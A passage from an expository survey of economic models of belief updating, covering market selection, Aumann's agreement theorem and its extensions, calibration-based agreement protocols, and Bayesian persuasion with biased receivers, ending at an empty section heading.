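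Consistently cautious updating is much less dangerous than random error. Massari proves that a conservative updater never loses all her wealth to a Bayesian who starts with the same list of models and sees the same evidence. If the true model is on the list, both learn it at similar speeds. If it isn't, and some mixture of the models predicts better than any one of them, a sufficiently cautious updater drives the Bayesian out of the market. In the earlier example, a fair coin convinces the Bayesian that the chance of heads is 0.3. Over 100 typical tosses after that, the wealth of a trader who still forecasts 0.5 would grow about 6,000-fold relative to the Bayesian's.

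Conservative updating is not always the best rule when a model is wrong. Bottazzi, Giachini and Ottaviani, in *Market selection and learning under model misspecification*, compared four ways of learning in two such situations and found no general ranking. Market selection is therefore a good argument for Bayesian agents in complete markets where somebody has the right model, and a weak one elsewhere. It doesn't apply to beliefs that nobody bets on, such as a voter's opinion of a party's policies.

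### How the models compare

The table compares the Bayesian agent with the main alternatives. "Consistency" refers to whether the agent's judgements and plans fit together, and so whether a bookmaker could exploit the agent.

| Model | What the agent needs to know | Ease of solution | Fit to evidence | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agent with the true model in its prior | All the states, a prior, and how the evidence arises | Easy in small problems, very hard in many networks | Often poor for stated probabilities | Full |
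| Satisficing | Its own pay-offs and an aspiration level | Easy for search; results in games depend on how aspirations move | Good for when people stop searching | No probabilities to exploit, but choices depend on search order |
| Judgement by heuristics | What an example resembles or what comes to mind | No general formula | Good for many errors, but often only after the event | Can break the laws of probability |
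| Reweighted or conservative updating | A prior and the likelihoods | Easy | Good within one problem, but the weights often change between problems | Open to a sure loss unless the agent foresees its updating |
| Learning from payoffs | Past payoffs, and for some rules forgone payoffs or opponents' actions | Easy to simulate, harder to prove results | Often better than equilibrium in long experiments | Reinforcement has no beliefs to exploit |
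| Averaging neighbours' opinions | The neighbours' latest opinions | Very easy | Close for the Indian villagers, less so for the Mexican students | Counts old information again |
| Costly attention | A full prior and the price of information | Fairly easy with entropy costs | Yields the widely used logit formula | Full, given what the agent observes |
| Bayesian agent with a wrong model | A prior over the wrong candidates | Standard tools apply, but someone must choose the wrong model | Explains lasting errors, but not beliefs that rise whatever the evidence | No sure loss, but can lose steadily on average |

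## Agreement theorems and what they need from agents

Economists value the Bayesian agent partly because they can prove theorems about groups of such agents. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved the best known of these: if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence. Most people disagree with someone they respect, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail in ordinary life. Some of these assumptions matter much less than others.

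### Knowing and common knowledge

An example of Aumann's shows how important the condition of "common knowledge" is. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4. Ann learns whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Bob learns only whether it is the 4. Each person's information divides the four possible states, one for each card, into groups, and the person knows only which group contains the true state. This division is called an information partition. Ann's is {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and Bob's is {1, 2, 3} and {4}.

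Suppose the card is a 1, and Ann and Bob each assess the probability that it is a 1 or a 4. Ann says 1/2 and Bob says 1/3. Ann knows Bob's posterior because it would be 1/3 whether the card was a 1 or a 2. Bob knows Ann's because it would be 1/2 for any card. So each knows the other's posterior, but the posteriors still differ. However, Bob thinks the card might be a 3, in which case Ann would think it might be a 4 and that Bob might therefore be certain. Bob thus doesn't know that Ann knows his posterior, so it isn't common knowledge.

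A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Aumann found an equivalent test that avoids checking this infinite list. An event is public if both people always know when it happens, which means it consists of whole groups from Ann's partition and also of whole groups from Bob's. A fact is common knowledge when a public event that guarantees it has happened. In the card game, the only public event is the full set of four cards. Bob's posterior isn't the same for all four, so it isn't common knowledge.

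The proof takes a few lines. Let K be a public event throughout which Ann's posterior for A is always a and Bob's is always b. K consists of several of Ann's groups, and for each group G

P(A and G) = a × P(G).

Adding these equations over all her groups in K gives

P(A and K) = a × P(K),

so a is the probability of A given K. The same addition over Bob's groups shows that b is also the probability of A given K. Therefore a = b.

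Aumann called his agreement theorem "mathematically trivial" once the framework is in place. But Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) recall in *Rational Dialogues* that when they were students in 1977, neither they nor their adviser, Kenneth Arrow, could believe the paper.

### Talking until they agree

People can make their posteriors common knowledge by announcing them in turn. In the card game, Ann first says 1/2, as Bob knew she would, so he learns nothing. Bob says 1/3, which makes it public that the card isn't the 4. If it were the 3, Ann would now know that and say 0. She says 1/2 again instead, so Bob rules out the 3 and moves to 1/2 himself.

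In 1982 Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such an exchange always ends in agreement if the number of states is finite. The estimates can swing back and forth before they settle. Bonanno and Nehring (1997), in a survey also called *Agreeing to Disagree*, describe two scientists who run different experiments on a proposition that both consider 75% likely. One announces 86% and then 78%, while the other announces 71%, then 88%, then 78%. The proposition is false, so both end up slightly further from the truth than they were before the experiments.

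In these theorems, people reach agreement by treating each other's probabilities as clues to what the other has seen, rather than by averaging their opinions. These clues can be poor. Suppose Ann and Bob are studying a coin and consider every bias equally likely. Ann tosses it four times and gets three heads, while Bob gets one head in four. Their probabilities of heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3, the same as if each had tossed the coin once, with Ann getting a head and Bob a tail. If neither knows how often the other tossed the coin, they may need several more exchanges to agree.

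Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that almost any finite sequence of opinions could be the start of a conversation between Bayesians, so a single transcript can rarely show that the speakers aren't Bayesian. In one of their examples, two people take turns saying 25%, four times in all, and then both jump to 75%. The only exception is a sequence in which one speaker claims complete certainty and the other doesn't immediately agree.

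Averages over many conversations reveal more than a single conversation does. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) uses a result of Robin Hanson's about such averages. Suppose Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice replies that she thinks it is 90%. A real person in Bob's position might go up to 10% or 15% out of respect for her. But if the two are Bayesians whose common prior is correct, Bob's next answer must average 90% over all the conversations that start this way. Aaronson writes that Alice herself should expect 90%, which is slightly too strong, because she may know more than Bob can infer from her number. In the card game, for example, Ann always opens with 1/2, and Bob's reply averages 1/2 over the four cards, but when the card is a 1, she can be sure that he will say 1/3.

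### Why Bayesian agents would not speculate

The adding-up argument also rules out many bets. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann and Bob each expect to gain from a bet between them. Then their average winnings over the public event must both be positive, which is impossible because each wins what the other loses. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) extended this to markets. If risk-averse traders have already divided goods and risks so well that no further trade could benefit them all, private information can't lead them to trade again. An offer to sell reveals that the seller has bad news, so the buyer withdraws. This no-trade theorem is awkward for economists because people trade shares in huge volumes, and much of that trade looks like speculation. The problem arises even when traders don't know one another's individual opinions. Richard McKelvey and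 Talbot Page proved in 1986 that if the average opinion is common knowledge, all the opinions must be the same.

### Different biases and shared biases

Aumann's proof uses Bayes' rule in its first equation, which sets Ann's posterior equal to the correct probability of A given her group. The theorem can easily fail for agents who update in other ways. Suppose Ann and Bob both start at 50% and watch the same signal, which is four times as likely if A is true. Ann follows Bayes' rule and says 80%. Bob follows Grether's rule with c = 0.5, so he multiplies the odds by 2 instead of 4 and says 67%. They have the same prior and the same evidence, and each can know exactly how the other got their answer, but they still agree to disagree and further conversation won't help.

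Aumann himself wrote that the theorem might count as evidence against the common prior, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. But he added that they may suspect each other of systematic biases like those Tversky and Kahneman had described two years earlier.

A bias that both people share needn't prevent agreement. If Ann also had c = 0.5, both would say 67%. More generally, suppose that each person's stated probability is h(p), where p is the correct posterior and h is the same one-to-one function for both. If the stated numbers are common knowledge, then so are the correct posteriors. These are equal by Aumann's theorem, so the stated numbers are equal too. The function doesn't have to be one-to-one, as long as it never reverses the order of two probabilities. For instance, if two people round to the nearest 10% and their rounded answers are common knowledge, those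 answers must be equal.

This result is useful for anyone who wants to keep agreement without assuming Bayes' rule, but its conditions are demanding. The two people must have the same bias, and estimates of c differ widely between people and between problems. The distortion must also depend only on the correct posterior. Conservative updating does not meet this condition, because its result also depends on how the evidence is grouped. Two people who always move the same fraction of the way to the Bayesian posterior, but see the same cards in different batches, could knowingly disagree. To reach agreement by talking, each person must also know how the other distorts, or they will misread each other's numbers.

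The proof also traces a known disagreement to errors in people's posteriors. Over the public event K, each person's correct posteriors average to the probability of A given K. If Ann always says 80% and Bob always says 67%, the 13-point gap must equal the difference between their average errors. Hanson developed this idea in *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003), about people who want to be Bayesians with a common prior but can't do all the calculations. He argued that when such people knowingly disagree about a fact, they must also disagree about how large their errors are. Better information about the fact won't settle that second disagreement, since each can still think the other made the mistakes.

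### Agreement without probabilities

Cave and Bacharach independently proved in the 1980s that the theorem doesn't need probabilities. Aumann illustrated their result with a story he credited to Bacharach. Two detectives from the same police school work separately on a murder. The night before they must report, they tell each other whom they plan to arrest, but not why. If their plans are then common knowledge, they must be planning to arrest the same person.

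The proof assumes that the detectives apply the same rule to whatever they know, and that the rule satisfies a version of Savage's sure-thing principle. If the rule prescribes the same action for each of several mutually exclusive pieces of information, it must also prescribe that action for someone who knows only that one of them is true. A detective who would arrest the butler whether the bloodstain is type A, B, AB or O should arrest him without having the stain tested. This principle replaces the addition in Aumann's proof. If Ann takes the same action in each of her groups in K, the rule prescribes that action for someone who knows only K, and the same is true for Bob.

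Sensible rules can violate the principle. Suppose two doctors both order a test whenever they put the probability of a disease between 30% and 70%. Ann has examined the patient, and her examinations always lead her to a probability of either 20% or 80%, equally often. Bob has no evidence and puts the probability at 50%. It can be common knowledge that he wants the test and she doesn't, although both are perfect Bayesians who follow the same rule.

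Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to satisficers and reinforcement learners because they have no posteriors to compare, but the version for actions covers some satisficers. Simon's agent accepts an option if every outcome she considers possible is satisfactory. If Ann accepts throughout K, every state in K must give a satisfactory outcome. If Bob has the same aspiration level and rejects throughout K, some state in K must give an unsatisfactory one. These can't both be true, so they can't knowingly disagree about the option. However, their aspiration levels will often differ, because these change with experience.

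A reinforcement learner is further from agreement. She chooses at random, with probabilities that depend only on her own past payoffs. Two learners who started out identical may favour different actions because they had different luck, and telling each other what they plan to do doesn't change either one's probabilities.

The sure-thing principle is harder to state correctly than the story suggests. Bonanno and Nehring report a counterexample by Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum. There are three suspects, A, B and C, and the detectives' rule is as follows:

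- If you know who did it, indict that person.
- If you have cleared exactly one suspect, arrest whichever of the other two comes first in the alphabet.
- If you have cleared nobody, make no arrest.

Columbo has cleared C, so he plans to arrest A. Maigret has no clues. When he hears Columbo's plan, he can infer that Columbo has cleared either B or C, but he can't tell which, so he still makes no arrest and they agree to disagree. The rule seems to respect the sure-thing principle because "A or B did it" and "A or C did it" aren't mutually exclusive. But Columbo's two possible situations are mutually exclusive, and he would arrest A in either.

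Samet (2010), in *Agreeing to disagree*, traces the problem to comparing what one person knows in two different situations. It makes no sense to imagine Columbo knowing strictly less than he does, because if he didn't know a fact, he would know that he didn't know it. Samet instead compares two people in the same situation. His principle is that if Bob knows Alice's decision, and knows that she knows at least as much as he does, he should make the same decision. Maigret violates this principle when he decides differently from Columbo.

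Samet also assumes that one could add a detective called Dummy, who gets all his information from television, without violating the principle. The theorem then follows. If Dummy knows only what is common knowledge between Alice and Bob, he knows both their decisions and knows that each of them is at least as well informed as he is. By the principle, he must make the same decision as each of them, so their decisions must be the same.

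In this version, a simple rule must defer to people who know more in order to preserve agreement. Real people often don't, as the experiment with Indian villagers and Mexican students showed. Tarbush (2011), in *Generalisation of Samet's (2010) agreement theorem*, extends the result to people with false beliefs, but his example shows how strong the assumption about Dummy then becomes. If one person is always certain that a statement is true and another is always certain that it is false, adding Dummy still forces them to act alike.

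### Overlooking one's own ignorance

Information partitions assume that people infer everything they can from what they don't observe. In *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, Geanakoplos (2021, written in 1989) gives the example of scientists who would notice gamma rays if the ozone layer were decaying. If there are no gamma rays, they could conclude that the ozone layer is safe, but they may never think to look and so remain in doubt. Such a person doesn't know a fact and doesn't realise that she doesn't know it.

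Agreement still holds at this point, but betting is no longer ruled out. One of Geanakoplos's examples has three states, which could be low, middling and high company profits, with probabilities 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. If profits are middling, Ann finds out. If they are low, she notices only that they aren't high, and if they are high, only that they aren't low. In both these cases she could work out the truth, because she would have heard if profits were middling, but this doesn't occur to her. She therefore gives middling profits a probability of either 60% or 100%, and always accepts an even bet of $1 on them. She wins three times in seven and loses about 14 cents per bet on average. Bob, who knows only the original probabilities, gladly takes the other side, and all of this can be common knowledge.

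Ann's exact probability still isn't common knowledge, since it could be 60% or 100%. Samet (1990), in *Ignoring ignorance and Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that agents who are ignorant of their own ignorance can't agree to disagree if they never rule out the truth and always know what they know. This is because the addition step of Aumann's proof still works when Ann's groups overlap. One can cover each state exactly once by adding {low, middling} to {middling, high} and subtracting {middling}. If her posterior for some event were the same number in all three groups, that number would therefore also be the overall probability. The same argument fails for inequalities because subtraction reverses them, so her posterior for middling profits can be above 50% in every group although the overall probability is only 43%.

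Geanakoplos turned this into exact conditions. People who never rule out the truth are guaranteed to agree if and only if adding and subtracting groups in this way can cover every self-evident event (one that the person always notices when it happens). Ruling out bets that are common knowledge requires covering every such event by addition alone.

A different oversight, knowing something without knowing that one knows it, does break agreement. Suppose profits are equally likely to be low, middling or high. When profits are low, Ann rules out high ones, and otherwise she rules out low ones. The sets of states she considers possible are therefore {low, middling} and {middling, high}, and no combination of these sets covers each state exactly once. She always puts the probability of middling profits at 50%, while Bob, who has no information, puts it at 33%, and both can know this. When profits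 are low, Ann knows that they aren't high, but she doesn't know that she knows it, because she thinks they may be middling, and in that case she wouldn't have ruled out high ones.

### How long agreement takes

A conversation that is certain to end in agreement might still outlast the speakers. Aaronson began with the conjecture that this was why honest, rational people disagree, and proved himself wrong. Suppose two Bayesians with a common prior want their estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1 to differ by at most e, except in a fraction f of cases. The number of messages they need is at most of the order of

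1 / (e² × f),

however much each of them knows. This holds even if each message contains only two bits. If N people pass messages around a network in which any message can reach anyone in at most d steps, they need of the order of N × d² / (e² × f).

Computing a posterior in a network can be PSPACE-hard, but Aaronson's agents only have to come close most of the time. They estimate probabilities by sampling states that fit what they know, and add a little random noise to their messages to hide the sampling errors. The amount of computation doesn't grow with how much they know, but it is exponential in 1/(f³e⁶). That expression is a billion when e and f are both 0.1, and Aaronson concedes that the method isn't practical.

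### Calibration in place of Bayes' rule

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar bound for agents who needn't be Bayesian. It describes a doctor and a prediction program that see a new patient each day. The program has learned from far more patients than the doctor will ever see, while the doctor notices things that are hard to enter into a computer, such as how a patient reacts to touch. They take turns stating a probability, such as the probability that the patient has a certain disease, until their numbers are within e of each other. Then they both learn the truth.

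A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it assigns probability p happen a fraction p of the time. Collina and colleagues require a somewhat stronger condition, conversation calibration. In each round of the conversation, and for any two numbers v and v′, the average outcome must be v over the days on which the program said v just after the doctor said v′. For example, over the days on which the doctor says 30% and the program replies 50% in a given round, half of the patients must have the disease. The doctor must meet the same condition when replying to the program.

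A Bayesian agent with a correct prior meets this condition automatically. Its posterior takes account of everything it has seen, including the whole conversation, so whenever it says 50%, the chance is 50%. This remains true when those occasions are grouped by what the doctor said last, for the same reason that Ann's groups in Aumann's proof added up to the right total.

Agreement can be proved by tracking average squared error. On days when the doctor says 30%, the program then outputs 50% and half of the patients are ill, the doctor's average squared error is 0.29 and the program's is 0.25. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the 0.2 gap between their predictions. In general, a calibrated prediction that differs from the previous one by more than e reduces the average squared error on those days by more than e². If the predictions differ by that much on more than a fraction f of all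 days, each round reduces the overall error by more than e² × f. Squared error can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(e² × f) such rounds.

With e and f both at 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rounds, which is a loose worst-case bound. If the opening predictions are calibrated, their average squared error is at most 0.25, which lowers the limit to about 250 rounds. That is still too many for a doctor, but conversations may end much sooner, and every round that corrects a large disagreement makes the predictions more accurate.

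The limit on the number of rounds is lower if the two exchange recommendations, such as "treat" or "order a scan", instead of probabilities. They agree when each thinks the other's recommendation is within e of the best one, with the value of every result measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Calibration now means that each party's predictions are right on average for every pair of recommendations. When one party overrules the other by more than e, the patient therefore gains more than e on average, instead of e². The limit becomes 1/(e × f), or 100 rounds, however many outcomes are possible. The limit for exchanging probabilities grows in proportion to the number of outcomes, so with twenty possible diagnoses it is 20,000 rounds.

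Conversation calibration is much easier to achieve than Bayesian updating, and it doesn't require either party to have a prior, let alone a common one. If the parties round to the nearest 10%, the program has to be right on average for each of 121 pairs of numbers in a given round. A Bayesian has to be right for every possible conversation so far, and there are over 200 million possible conversations after eight messages. Collina and colleagues give an efficient method for turning any prediction program into one that approximately meets the calibration condition, whoever it is talking to.

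Being Bayesian is neither necessary nor sufficient for passing this test. In the earlier example of a fair coin and two wrong candidate rates, the Bayesian ended up badly calibrated, while the conservative updater's forecasts became correct. Bob, whose c is 0.5, fails because he says 67% when the event happens 80% of the time. He can correct this without learning Bayes' rule if he records what happens on the days he says 67%.

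The method can't make the doctor calibrated, though. If she isn't, her replies may increase the error that the program's replies reduce, and the bound no longer holds. The evidence on how people update suggests that her unaided estimates would often be miscalibrated. Feedback can help, but a real doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out. Alice and Bob can't use this approach to settle the future of quantum computers, because they have a single question about 2050 and would need a long series of similar questions with known answers.

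### When agreement also pools information

Two people can agree without using most of what they know. Suppose Ann and Bob each toss a fair coin in private, and the question is whether the coins match. Both say 50%, and both know that the other says 50%, so they have no disagreement left to discuss. If they had shown each other their coins, they would have known the answer. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, give an example of this kind and ask when agreement can't leave information unused in this way.

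They answer by comparing three sets of prediction rules: those that use only Ann's information, those that use only Bob's, and a benchmark set that uses both. The condition is that whenever a benchmark rule predicts better than a constant guess, at least one rule that uses only Ann's or only Bob's information must also do so, even if only slightly. The coin example fails this condition because the two tosses together determine the outcome being predicted, but knowing just one of them doesn't improve the prediction.

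Ann and Bob must also meet a stricter version of conversation calibration, which requires that, on the days with any given pair of numbers, neither could have done better by switching to one of the rules based on his or her own information. If both conditions hold, their final predictions are about as accurate as those of the best rule in the benchmark set, even though they exchange only predictions.

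Linear rules, which add up the available measurements with fixed weights, satisfy the first condition. If a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's measurements helps to predict the outcome, Ann's part or Bob's part must help on its own. Collina and colleagues conclude that two Bayesians who share a correct prior and reach agreement predict at least as well as the best linear rule that uses all their information, whatever the prior is. For the two coins, the best linear rule always predicts 50%.

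## Persuasion theory with receivers who are not Bayesian

In theories of persuasion, a sender wants a receiver to act in a certain way and controls what evidence she sees, whereas people in the agreement theorems report their beliefs honestly. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked how much the sender can gain if the receiver is a Bayesian agent who knows exactly what the sender is doing. Their solution relies on the averaging property of Bayes' rule, but it also works for many biased receivers.

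### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. She acquits everyone if she learns nothing more, and convicts 30% if an investigation always reveals the truth.

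The prosecutor can do better by choosing which witnesses to call and which tests to order. He must report the full result, but he can choose an investigation that is sometimes wrong. The best one for him produces an incriminating result for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent then get an incriminating result. When the judge sees this result, she correctly puts the probability of guilt at 50% and convicts. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent.

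The judge gains nothing from the investigation. She wrongly convicts 30 of every 100 defendants, so she is right 70% of the time, just as she would be if she acquitted everybody.

The prosecutor's success depends on committing in advance to what he will report. If he could change the report after learning the truth, he would report an incriminating result every time, and the judge would ignore him. Frechette (2017) presented a laboratory experiment that varies this commitment. The sender chooses a plan for what to say about the colour of a ball, sees the ball, and may then secretly revise the plan. The receiver gets the message from the original plan with a fixed probability, which is 1 in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model.

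### Choosing posteriors instead of evidence

The judge's posterior is 50% for 60% of defendants and zero for the rest, which averages to 30%, her prior. Bayes' rule requires this, whatever the prosecutor does. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that it requires nothing else. The sender can produce any set of posteriors that averages to the prior. If he wants a result to occur with probability τ and lead to a posterior μ, that result must appear in each state with probability

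μ(state) × τ / prior(state).

For an incriminating result when the defendant is innocent, this is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, or 3/7.

The sender can therefore choose the posteriors directly, without considering particular witnesses or tests. He can find the best ones from a graph of his payoff against the judge's posterior. The prosecutor's graph is a step, with a payoff of 0 for posteriors below 50% and 1 from 50% upwards. He can also reach any point on a straight line between two points of the graph by designing an investigation that leads sometimes to one posterior and sometimes to the other.

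The lowest curve that lies on or above the graph and never bends upwards shows the best he can do at each prior. Finding this curve is called concavification. In the prosecutor's case, the curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a posterior of 0% to 1 at 50%, and is flat after that. Its height at the prior of 30% is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which is the highest conviction rate he can achieve. The two ends of the sloping line, 0% and 50%, are the posteriors he should produce.

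If the graph never bends upwards, the curve coincides with it and the sender should reveal nothing. If the graph never bends downwards, he should reveal everything.

### Judges with biased updating

*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) keeps the sender Bayesian but lets the receiver make mistakes in updating. Suppose the judge is conservative and moves only a fraction g of the way from her prior of 30% to the correct posterior. If g is 0.8, she reaches the 50% she needs to convict only when the correct posterior is 55%, since 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 55% = 50%. The prosecutor has to include fewer innocent people among those with incriminating results, and his conviction rate falls to 0.3/0.55, or 54.5%. If g is 0.5, he needs a correct posterior of 70% and gets a conviction rate of 42.9%. If g is below 2/7, even proof of guilt leaves the judge under 50%, so she never convicts.

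A judge who neglects base rates is easier to persuade. Under Grether's rule with c = 1 and d = 0.5, she replaces the prior odds of guilt, 3 to 7 or 0.43, with their square root, 0.65. She convicts on evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, whereas a Bayesian judge needs 2.3. The prosecutor can therefore let 65% of innocent defendants get an incriminating result, which raises his conviction rate to about 76%.

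The table compares these judges when the prosecutor uses the best investigation against each. The last row uses the average weights Benjamin estimated from experiments that paid people for accuracy.

| Judge | Lowest correct posterior at which she convicts | Conviction rate | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Conservative, g = 0.8 | 55% | 54.5% | 75.5% |
| Conservative, g = 0.5 | 70% | 42.9% | 87.1% |
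| Conservative, g below 2/7 | never convicts | 0% | 70% |
| Base-rate neglect, c = 1 and d = 0.5 | 40% | 76% | 54% |
| Grether's rule, c = 0.38 and d = 0.43 | 53% | 57% | 73% |

A judge who is moderately conservative in updating her beliefs makes fewer mistakes than a Bayesian judge, because the prosecutor has to give her better evidence. A judge who neglects base rates makes more mistakes than she would if she acquitted everybody.

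In the last row, two large errors nearly cancel. When the threshold is 50%, only the ratio of d to c matters, and a judge whose c and d are equal convicts exactly when a Bayesian agent would. But c varies too much between problems for anyone to rely on the errors cancelling.

De Clippel and Zhang also show that a bias can protect a consumer. Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth any amount between $0 and $1 to her, and she could instead spend her money on something worth 60 cents. The firm wants her to buy its product. If she is Bayesian, the firm tells her only whether the product is worth more than 20 cents. The average value above that point is 60 cents, just enough to persuade her. She buys 80% of the time and gets 60 cents on average, so she gains nothing over the alternative.

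Now suppose she moves her estimate only a third of the way from her prior of 50 cents to the Bayesian estimate. To persuade her to buy, the firm must limit its recommendations to cases where the product is worth more than 60 cents. A recommended product is then worth 80 cents on average, so a recommendation raises her estimate to 60. She buys exactly when she should and gets 68 cents on average.

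### Why the method still works

The prosecutor updates correctly, so his posteriors must still average to the prior. If each correct posterior determines the judge's belief, it also determines her verdict. The prosecutor can therefore plot his payoff against the correct posterior instead of hers and apply concavification as before. For a judge with g = 0.8, the step in the graph moves from 50% to 55%.

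De Clippel and Zhang call an updating rule a systematic distortion if it has this property. Formally, the receiver's belief is

D(correct posterior),

where the function D may depend on the prior but not on how the evidence came about.

They also show that a rule is a systematic distortion exactly when, for any given prior, multiplying the likelihood of a result by the same factor in every state never changes the belief that follows. For example, if one test is positive for 80% of guilty people and 40% of innocent ones, and another is positive for 20% and 10%, a positive result on either must lead to the same belief. The belief also can't depend on what the result is called or what else the test might have found.

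Several rules meet the condition that the receiver's belief after a signal depends only on the prior and the correct posterior. Grether's rule meets it because it raises each likelihood to the power c, so a common factor of 4 becomes a common factor of 4ᶜ and cancels. Conservative updating meets it by definition. Cripps's divisible rules also meet it, as does a Bayesian receiver whose prior differs from the sender's.

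Two rules for handling several pieces of evidence fail. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely, and the prosecutor orders two tests with these results:

| Positive results | Guilty | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests | 25% | 25% |
| First test only | 25% | 0% |
| Second test only | 25% | 0% |
| Neither test | 25% | 75% |

Two positives are equally likely whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, so the correct posterior is 50%. But each test alone is positive for half of the guilty and a quarter of the innocent, so one positive considered by itself implies a 67% probability of guilt. A judge who reads the two results separately and averages her conclusions therefore arrives at 67%. A judge who ignores the correlation between the tests doubles the odds of guilt twice and arrives at 80%.

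Now suppose both tests are positive for half of the guilty and half of the innocent. A quarter of the guilty still test positive only on the first test and another quarter only on the second, while the other half of the innocent test negative on both. The correct posterior after two positives is still 50%, but the averaging judge now says 60% and the judge who ignores correlation says 69%, so knowing the correct posterior isn't enough to predict what either will do.

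Rabin and Schrag's agent, who sometimes misreads contrary evidence, does not satisfy the definition because the same evidence can leave her with either of two beliefs. A receiver for whom attention takes effort can satisfy it if her payoffs are fixed and the effort depends on how her beliefs about the state change. In a model by Alexander Bloedel and Ilya Segal, the effort depends instead on the mutual information between the sender's signal and what she perceives, which measures how much one reveals about the other. How closely she reads a report then depends on what else the investigation could have found, so she does not satisfy the definition.

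### When a recommendation isn't enough

With a Bayesian receiver, the sender never needs to report more than a recommended action. A judge who would convict after either of two results will also convict if she learns only that one of them occurred. This simplifies the theory, because the sender needs no more possible reports than there are actions.

A biased receiver may not behave this way. Suppose a patient has one of three conditions, each equally likely. Surgery helps with conditions 1 and 2 but is dangerous with condition 3, so she agrees to it only if she puts the probability of condition 3 at 25% or less. The doctor has a test that returns X for everyone with condition 1 and half of those with condition 3, and Y for everyone else. After either result, the correct probability of condition 3 is one-third.

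This patient follows Grether's rule with c = 2 and d = 1, so she squares the likelihoods. After an X, she gives condition 1 a weight of 1 and condition 3 a weight of ¼. She therefore puts the probability of condition 3 at 20% and accepts surgery. She also accepts after a Y. But if the doctor replaced both results with "have the operation", she would hear this whatever her condition was. She would learn nothing, so her probability of condition 3 would stay at one-third and she would refuse.

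De Clippel and Zhang prove that the sender needs only to recommend actions if the distorted belief for any mixture of two correct posteriors is a mixture of their distorted beliefs. Conservative updating meets this condition, as does a Bayesian receiver with a different prior. Grether's rule meets it when c = 1, but not for any other value of c when there are more than two states. If the condition fails, the sender may need more reports than there are actions. But for any systematic distortion, he never needs more reports than there are states if a best investigation exists.

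### No general ranking of biases

The prosecutor would always prefer a less conservative judge. De Clippel and Zhang show that this is true of any sender who wants the same action whatever the facts are, but not of every sender.

In their example, a manager must decide whether to give a new project to Abe, to Bob or to nobody. The project has a 50% chance of success, and Abe designs the study that will inform her. If he runs the project, he gains 1 when it succeeds and loses 2 when it fails. The manager prefers Bob if she thinks success is more than 80% likely, because he would get more out of a good project. Abe therefore wants her to be fairly confident of success, but not more than 80% confident.

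If she is Bayesian, his best study raises her probability that the project will succeed to exactly 80% five times in eight, and otherwise shows that it will fail. His expected payoff is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 when she picks him, and 0.25 overall. If she moves only 90% of the way from her prior to the correct posterior, he can raise the correct probability to 83% while her own stays at 80%, the most she can believe without turning to Bob. He then gets the project 60% of the time instead of 62.5%, but it fails less often, and his overall expected payoff rises to 0.30.

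De Clippel and Zhang prove a result about any two different systematic distortions that never map two correct posteriors to the same belief. In some problems the sender prefers a receiver who uses the first distortion, and in others a receiver who uses the second. Bayes' rule is itself one of these rules, so a biased receiver is not in general easier or harder to persuade than a Bayesian one.

### When the sender doesn't know the rule

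The prosecutor's best investigation is fragile because it raises a Bayesian judge's belief in guilt to exactly the 50% needed to convict, so a judge who is even slightly conservative would never convict. If he fears that her belief might be up to five percentage points too low, he can aim for a correct posterior of 55%. The probability of conviction is then 54.5% for any error within that range.

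The prosecutor can also plan for a mixture of judges. If one in ten has g = 0.5 and the rest are Bayesian, he should ignore the conservative ones and aim for a posterior of 50%, which gives him a conviction rate of 54%. If half are conservative, he should aim for a posterior of 70%, which gives him a conviction rate of 42.9% with every judge. Concavification still works, because he only has to plot his payoff averaged over the kinds of judge.

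*Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) cites laboratory evidence that people's behaviour in persuasion problems can depart from the Bayesian prediction, and that linear updating approximately describes this behaviour. Conservative updating is one kind of linear updating, so a real prosecutor would probably be wise to leave some margin. But economists have much less evidence about persuasion problems than about card problems, and it doesn't give a value of g to use in court.

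### Many copies of the same report

A receiver who ignores correlation is far easier to manipulate. Suppose the prosecutor commissions one report and has ten experts repeat it, and the judge treats them as independent. Each copy needs a likelihood ratio of only 1.09, because she will multiply the odds by that number ten times. The report can therefore incriminate 92% of innocent defendants, and she convicts 94% of all defendants. The correct probability of guilt after such a report is 32%, hardly more than before.

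With a hundred copies, she would convict over 99%. De Clippel and Zhang describe a more general result proved by Gilat Levy, Inés Moreno de Barreda and Ronny Razin. By sending enough suitably correlated signals, the sender can come as close as he likes to getting his preferred action in every state.

This depends on the judge never noticing that the experts all agree. That assumption is more plausible when the copies reach her through different channels, such as newspapers that all used the same press release.

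### Revealing evidence in stages

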